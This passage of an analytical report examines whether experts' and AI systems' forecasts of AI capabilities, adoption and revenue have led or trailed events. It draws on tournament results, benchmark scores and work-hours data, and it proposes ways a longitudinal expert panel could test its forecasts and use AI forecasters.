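If this explanation is right, experts are likely to be late to notice changes in the share of US working hours that AI assists, because it is a national average and researchers have already had to revise their estimate of its starting level. An institute could expect its members to do better on questions about things they can see for themselves, such as whether their own employer still hires for a certain job. But this rests on a few cases, and three of the cases in which experts were late concern productivity.

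The comparison is also biased because it starts from shifts that people now know about, so it leaves out most of the times experts announced a change that never came. These false alarms matter because anyone can be early by warning all the time. Suppose 20 slow shifts seem possible and four of them happen. An expert who warned of all 20 would have caught all four in advance, but 16 of her warnings would have been wrong. Tetlock's forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, and Bright Line Watch's experts have been too pessimistic. A fair test of a panel would record every large revision when it happens, whether or not a real shift follows.

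## Have forecasts about AI led or trailed events?

Forecasts of what AI systems can do have mostly trailed events. AI has repeatedly reached the scores that experts and superforecasters expected earlier than they predicted, often by years, although the forecasts in one survey of AI enthusiasts were close. Forecasts of AI's effects on work and society have overestimated some changes and underestimated others, and most of LEAP's questions about these effects can't be answered until 2028 or later. A panel leads events if revisions to its forecasts predict later changes, but nobody seems to have published a test of this for AI.

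### Capabilities

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities participants had given to results that AI later achieved.

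| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results depend on how fast language models improve, so the forecasters made one mistake about speed rather than four separate ones. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'.

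The experts' better record on AI may be partly luck, because general optimism about technology could have produced it without any special insight into AI. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about two other technologies, and there they were further from the truth. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the total was 0.01 million. The tournament also included few AI specialists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts only five to nine of them on the questions about when advanced AI will arrive.

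Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the tournament can't show how quickly they would have caught up. The largest forecast revision in the AI Impacts surveys came in the first survey after that release, which gives a hint.

LEAP's experts have had a similar experience on three measures of capability. The first is the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026, and GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post noted in a comment that GPT-5.2's set had only 15 problems. The best models had each solved one, the median forecast amounted to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and several companies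 were trying, so this result alone could be luck.

Later evidence makes luck less likely. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. If that set also had 15 problems, AI solved eight, which would happen by luck less than once in 1,000 tries. The survey closed on 20 December, so within days of the experts' answers, AI could already do far more than they had forecast for the following year.

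The second measure is METR's 80% time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which METR added during LEAP's Wave 8, had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was close to the 3.4 hours experts had forecast for the end of 2026, with more than seven months to go.

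A rise from the 1.5-hour baseline to 3.4 hours implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. Todd, a LEAP member who writes about AI, forecast six hours, which implied doubling about every four months. The disagreement was therefore about whether recent rapid growth would last.

The forecast for the third measure, FrontierMath, looks like the largest miss but is the hardest to score. In summer 2025, when the best model solved 19% of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers, the median expert expected the best score to reach 75% by the end of 2030. Just 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected at least 90% by then. Todd reports scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026.

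However, Epoch corrected the benchmark's faulty problems in between. According to Murphy and colleagues, if Epoch changes the existing problems, the institute will commission a test on the original April 2025 set. If many official answers in that set are wrong, the experts' 75% could turn out to be too high for a reason unrelated to AI.

### A crowd that came close

Epoch AI reviewed the first round of the AI Futures Project's yearly survey, in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025, and found less one-sided results. The survey's benchmarks cover machine-learning engineering (RE-Bench, on which human experts score 1), fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified), hacking competitions (Cybench), everyday computer use (OSWorld) and mathematics.

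| Question | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

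Forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, may be due to faulty problems in the benchmark, although according to the review these probably didn't hold scores down to 80%. However, in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that hadn't seen the answers might not score much above 84%.

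The crowd did well in large part because of who was in it. The organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. People with these views expect fast progress, and progress in 2025 was fast. In a slow year they would probably have done badly, while LEAP's more cautious experts would have done well. Some respondents also answered after OpenAI announced o3, when most of the rise in FrontierMath scores they were predicting had already happened.

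Todd's scoring covers a longer period and several groups. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He thinks someone would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. This is a useful rule of thumb, but he chose which forecasts to count, and it is too early to score the leaders' boldest claims, which Murphy and colleagues describe as predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

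He also has a stake in the answer, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. To his credit, he reports his own misses. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, though mathematicians have yet to confirm it. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected such a result around 2054, and LEAP's median expert had given it a 60% chance by 2040.

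Todd gives two reasons for his own slow forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. On a benchmark, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Five doublings take a score from 2% to 64%, whereas someone who adds two points each time expects 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, more than a year after the acceleration began, while economists took five years to recognise a change in productivity growth.

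### Work, money and public opinion

Three of LEAP's early questions concern AI-assisted work hours, private investment in AI and AI's electricity use. Only the first included a date that has passed. Besides the 18% for 2030, the median expert predicted that AI would assist 4% of US work hours in 2025 and 8% in 2027, according to the prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. Todd puts the measured share at the end of 2025 at 5.7%, so the experts' 2025 forecast seems to have been too low.

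This happened because the experts worked from an outdated baseline of 2%, from which the median expert expected the share to double, a rise of two points. The revised starting level was 4.1%, already above the forecast for a year later, and the share then rose by 1.6 points, or about 40%. The experts underestimated how much AI was already in use and were slightly too optimistic about how fast its use would grow. A scoring rule based only on the final level would count them as having underestimated AI.

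The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share at 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026, based on workers' own reports. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points each quarter, it will reach about 8.5% at the end of 2027 and 13% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach about 10% and 23%. The experts' forecast for 2027 therefore looks a little low, while their 18% for 2030 falls between the two projections.

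The other two questions, on investment and electricity, have no answers yet because their first forecasts are for 2027. The median expert expected investment to reach $260 billion in 2030, twice the 2024 level. The data for this question may miss spending by publicly traded companies and on data centres, so even a boom in data centre construction wouldn't show that the forecast was too low. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1%, and 12% in 2040.

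Outside LEAP, the clearest underestimates have been of revenue. The median respondent in Epoch's review expected about half of what the three companies earned. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the two- or threefold growth that many respondents expected would have given at most $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Forecasts were still too low a year later. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion by July.

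Respondents overestimated public concern about threefold, perhaps because people who worry about AI expect others to start worrying too. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. Those forecasts were accurate, but someone who always predicts no change would also have been right so far, and would be wrong when a large change came.

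### How an analyst could show a lead

A panel can lead events even if its figures are too low, and an accurate forecast does not necessarily lead them. Suppose AI's share of working hours grows by 0.3 percentage points a quarter and then by 0.6, while two panels revise their forecasts for 2030 every quarter.

| Quarter | Rise in the measured share | Panel A's revision | Panel B's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
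| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Fast growth followed both panels' revisions, but only Panel B led events. It raised its forecast in quarter 2, when the measured series showed no sign of a change. Panel A raised its forecast in quarter 3, when the faster growth was already in the data and anyone who had seen that figure could have predicted the next one.

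Economists test for this by asking whether revisions improve a prediction that already uses the series' own past:

next change = *a* + *b* × latest change + *c* × latest revision + error

In the example, *c* is zero for Panel A and 0.15 for Panel B. This test is a simple version of the test for Granger causality. To find out whether a panel trails, the analyst checks whether changes in the series predict the panel's next revision. A panel can both lead and trail, because experts may notice some things early and learn others from the statistics. The analyst must also use the figures that were available at the time. With today's figures for late 2024, LEAP's members would seem to have ignored a 4.1% share that they had not been shown.

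LEAP can't run this test yet. Its members have forecast work hours only once, so there are no revisions to compare with later growth. The one question it has repeated, on AI's importance in 2040, has no matching measured series. The work-hours series is also short, with seven quarterly readings from the end of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming. These give six changes and five pairs of successive changes, from which an analyst would have to estimate three numbers. Even if the correlation between revisions and later growth were 0.5 after allowing for the series' past, which would be high, an analyst would need about 30 quarters for an 80% chance of detecting it.

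A faster test could use the separate figures that Bick and colleagues publish for groups of occupations, such as production workers. Experts could forecast AI use in ten groups, and the analyst could check whether it then grew fastest in the groups whose forecasts the experts had raised most. Five pairs of changes for each group would give 50 observations. Comparing groups within the same quarter would also remove the effect of news that affects everyone. Sampling error would be a problem, though, because the study behind LEAP's question surveyed 3,216 people. Ten groups would have about 300 each, too few to measure a rise of 0.3 points in a quarter.

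Researchers have so far measured how accurate AI forecasts were rather than whether they led or trailed events. For example, in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined bias and accuracy in forecasts that a foundation commissioned in 2019, using the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. In an April 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues still listed finding indicators that predict longer-term progress as future work.

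The 2022 tournament provides the closest thing to a test of whether forecasts led events. The institute compared its participants with two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. On these questions, the participants' knowledge added little to what past data already showed.

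This is discouraging for a panel on slow change, because the institute says the simple rules did well partly in cases where variables moved slowly and trends persisted. But trend lines miss turning points, and experts are most valuable when they see one coming. They have little chance to show that skill in a period with few turning points. The tournament also tested single forecasts, whereas testing whether forecasts lead events requires tracking how they are revised.

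### Why benchmark records may not carry over

A panel's organizers will learn who is good at forecasting benchmarks long before they learn who is good at forecasting social change, and they will be tempted to trust the same people on both. One reason for caution is that, in Epoch's review, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean, as Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, do. Erdil expects transformative AI to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. We can't tell which of them is right from the accuracy of their benchmark forecasts.

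Benchmark scores have also risen much faster than workplace use. The best score on FrontierMath went from 2% in late 2024 to 94% in September 2026, while the share of US work hours that AI assists went from 4.1% to 6.3%. Benchmark tasks are well defined and give quick feedback, whereas companies have to fit AI into messy work organised around people. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that AI's capabilities don't reliably predict who adopts it, and that understanding why some workers take it up and others don't may matter as much.

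The contrast between fast capabilities and slow adoption is weaker if adoption is measured by revenue. In 2025 the AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold, while American workers' AI-assisted hours grew by about 40%. Part of the gap exists because the revenue is worldwide, but companies may also be paying for AI that runs without a worker using it, which a survey of workers' hours would miss. A forecaster could have been right about one measure and badly wrong about the other.

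Forecasters also have less data on social questions. They can extrapolate published benchmark scores, but good data on AI's effects are scarce and recent. Epoch's reviewer suggests collecting more of these data, which would help forecasters and make it possible to test whether forecasts lead events.

In late 2025, LEAP's members forecast the share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies who have at most a year's experience. The share had fallen from 15% in 2023 to 7%, and the median expert expected it to stay close to that level through 2040. The first forecast is for 2026, so LEAP will soon have an early result on this slow change in hiring. If the share is still 7%, the experts will have been right, but no more accurate than a forecast that repeated the latest figure.

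## Can AI forecasters check or replace the human panel?

AI forecasting systems now do about as well as skilled people on questions that resolve within months, so an institute could ask them the same questions it asks its experts each October. They can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering their earlier answers, which would help the institute test its wording and background figures. But nobody has shown that they can forecast a slow social change ten years ahead. Some panel members may also be consulting them already.

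### How good they are over a few months

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. The institute generates *dataset questions* automatically from published series such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes *market questions* from forecasting and betting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best one, built by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%.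 These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because a test like this can easily miss a modest gap.

The comparison also relies on human forecasts from 2024, when superforecasters last answered, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. It has to compare forecasters with one another because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect record means nothing if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment does superforecasting for clients, so it has a stake in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself says the extrapolation grows less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along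 with questions that ask for quantiles, as LEAP's often do.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events. However, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, calculated that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. (With 527 tests at the 5% level, about 26 forecasters would seem to beat the price by luck.) Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence of how either would do without a market price, which few panel questions have.

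The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, gives a second comparison. An AI system took third place in spring 2026. In the summer contest, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

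The Cup rewards entrants who are closest to the truth for longest, which probably helps an AI that can check the news every hour. Its human entrants also aren't necessarily the best human forecasters. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such contests as more like exhibitions than stringent head-to-head competitions.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten of its professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals, where zero means they did equally well.

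| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots appeared to fall behind in early 2025 but nearly closed the gap within a year. The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be significant, but four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best bots. An institute therefore gains nothing by adding AI forecasters indiscriminately.

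### Experts and AI on the same political events

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts from three AI companies (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) alongside those of the Metaculus community. For the six events that were also in Bright Line Watch's July 2026 survey of political scientists, it includes the experts' median forecast and a version corrected for their past pessimism. It also includes the AI systems' reasons and keeps questions on display after they resolve.

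The forecasts are hard to compare because they were made at different times. Mantic's system answered on 16 June, the experts had until 27 July, and the Metaculus figures date from 11 August. A gap between two forecasts may therefore reflect only the news that came out in between. An institute that wants to compare experts with AI should collect both sets of forecasts in the same week.

Six events are also too few to show who forecasts better. Suppose the events are independent and each has a 70% chance of happening. About a quarter of the time, a forecaster who always says 60% will still get a better squared-error score than one who correctly says 70%. And the AI systems can't check the experts' democracy ratings, which have no outcome to score against.

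### What a frozen model adds

Noise in a human panel's forecasts is hard to measure because panelists remember their earlier answers. A language model doesn't remember them if each run starts afresh. An institute could ask the same version of a model a hundred times what share of US working hours AI will assist in 2040. If the answers averaged 32% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the average would be half a point. FutureSearch charges a few dollars per forecast. At three dollars each, the hundred runs would cost $300, less than LEAP pays two experts for one wave.

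Running the model a hundred times measures its noise but not the experts', so the panel would still need its own retest. The runs also all come from one model, so if it is wrong about offices, their average will be wrong too.

Repeated runs are more useful for testing changes to the questionnaire. An institute could show the model the old 2% baseline for working hours in 400 runs and the revised 4.1% in another 400. With a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.7 points, against 3.4 for two groups of 150 experts. The institute could test twenty possible wordings this way and save its split ballots for the few that changed the model's forecasts most. Experts may still misread a phrase that makes no difference to a model, so wordings that have little effect on the model should still be tested with people.

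The institute could also measure how much a single report contributes to a forecast revision. Developers of forecasting systems already give them snapshots of old data and re-run past questions to see which instructions work best. Similarly, an institute could give a frozen model everything published by October 2027, then run it again without one influential report. The difference between the two forecasts would be the report's effect on the model. A human panel could do this only by keeping the report from some of its members, because experts who have read a report can't forecast as if they hadn't.

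Freezing a commercial forecasting system is harder than freezing a model. Cassi's system writes sub-questions, searches for recent information, filters it and combines forecasts from several models. The company improved parts of the system between January and July 2026. A change to any part may change the answers, so the institute would have to keep its own copies of the instructions and documents as well as the model.

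### Why it can't take an expert's place

A frozen model's training data goes out of date. In 2032, a version from 2026 would have information about the intervening years only from the documents the institute gave it. That might not be enough to interpret "assisted" as people use the word by then, because writers rarely explain what everyone knows.

Moving to a newer version of a model is like replacing a panellist. Suppose the old version gives a forecast of 32% in October 2026 and 35% a year later with new evidence, while the new version gives 41% with that same evidence. An institute that switched versions would report a rise of nine points, although only three came from the evidence and six from the new version. It can separate the two only by running both versions in the same month, which is impossible if the provider has already withdrawn the old one. Asking the new version to answer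 as if it were still 2026 wouldn't help much, because its training data may include what happened next. An institute can avoid this problem by using a model it can download and store, even if that model is less accurate than the best commercial system.

The bigger doubt is whether short-run skill carries over to the questions a longitudinal panel cares about. A forecast made in 2026 about 2040 looks 14 years ahead, which is 42 times the length of a four-month Cup. The systems will answer long-range questions (Preseen's has one about whether the NASDAQ will fall by at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030), but nobody can score those answers yet. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but he admits that competent AI forecasters haven't been around long enough to test this rigorously. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal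 test as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then asking it to forecast them.

AI forecasters are also weak on conditional questions, which LEAP has used to ask for forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's November 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts in the field thought the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Forecasting the effects of a policy is harder still, since nobody sees what would have happened without it. The institute is studying this with the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

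AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress alongside human experts. According to Astral Codex Ten, human and AI superforecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI's solution, which is still unconfirmed, came that September. A panel that had used these systems to check its forecasts of AI capabilities would have been reassured by their agreement.

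One explanation is that good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which works badly when a field speeds up. Others in the field think the poor results reflect one large error repeated across many related questions, and expect later forecasts to be more accurate. Telling a system to assume that AI will progress quickly doesn't fix the problem. Researchers told Astral Codex Ten that the system then raises all its AI forecasts without working out what the assumption implies.

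Finally, an AI forecaster works mainly from what people have written down. If a manager hasn't told anyone outside her firm that it has stopped hiring junior analysts, an AI forecaster can't report the change.

### A model as the facilitator

AI could also help run the procedure. In 2025 Calleo and Pilla proposed Real-Time AI Delphi, which combines AI with the real-time Delphi. A language model could rewrite participants' reasons within seconds so that clumsily worded ones get a fair reading, a step that the real-time format dropped.

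A slanted summary would reach the whole panel. If the model tends to leave out doubts about how fast firms will adopt AI, members may raise their forecasts. To test for this, the organisers could show the original comments to a random half of the panel. If the two halves revise their forecasts differently, the summaries are affecting the result.

A model could also take part as a panellist, but the organisers should show its forecast separately from the group's median. If they counted each of 100 runs as a separate answer, the model's answers would outnumber those of 80 experts.

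### When the experts ask the same AI

Some experts already use AI in their work. Riviere treats Mantic's system as if it were another professional forecaster. *Telling the Future* reports that top human forecasters use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Language models drafted the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues. A panel recruited from people like these will include some AI-assisted answers whether or not the institute allows them.

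Consulting the same AI model could make each expert more accurate but the panel's average less accurate. Suppose 200 experts are each typically off by 10 points, and their errors are unrelated. Their average is then typically off by only 0.7 points. Now suppose they all give 30% weight to the answer of one model, which is also typically off by 10 points. Each expert's typical error falls to 7.6 points, because her own error and the model's partly cancel. But the average is now typically off by about 3 points, because every answer contains the same share of the model's error.

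The example exaggerates the harm, since experts' errors are never completely unrelated. If their errors already have a correlation of 0.05, consulting the model raises the average's typical error from 2.3 points to 3.4. If the model is typically off by only 5 points, consulting it instead lowers the error slightly, to 2.2. A good enough model would help the panel, but nobody knows how accurate it would be on questions about 2040.

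For a longitudinal panel, a constant error in the model would matter less than a change of version. If half the members give the model's forecast 30% of the weight in their own, and its provider replaces it with a version whose forecast is six points higher, the panel's average rises by 0.9 points with no new evidence. Members' explanations would be less help than usual in spotting this, because experts who give the same reason may have noticed the same thing or asked the same chatbot.

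How much any of this happens in real panels is conjecture, but an institute could measure it cheaply. In each wave, it could ask members which AI system, if any, they used for a question. Members who use AI may differ from the rest in other ways, so a better test would be to ask a random half of the panel to answer a few questions without it. The institute could then compare how closely each half's answers cluster, and check whether the AI-assisted half's forecasts shift when a provider releases a new version of its system.
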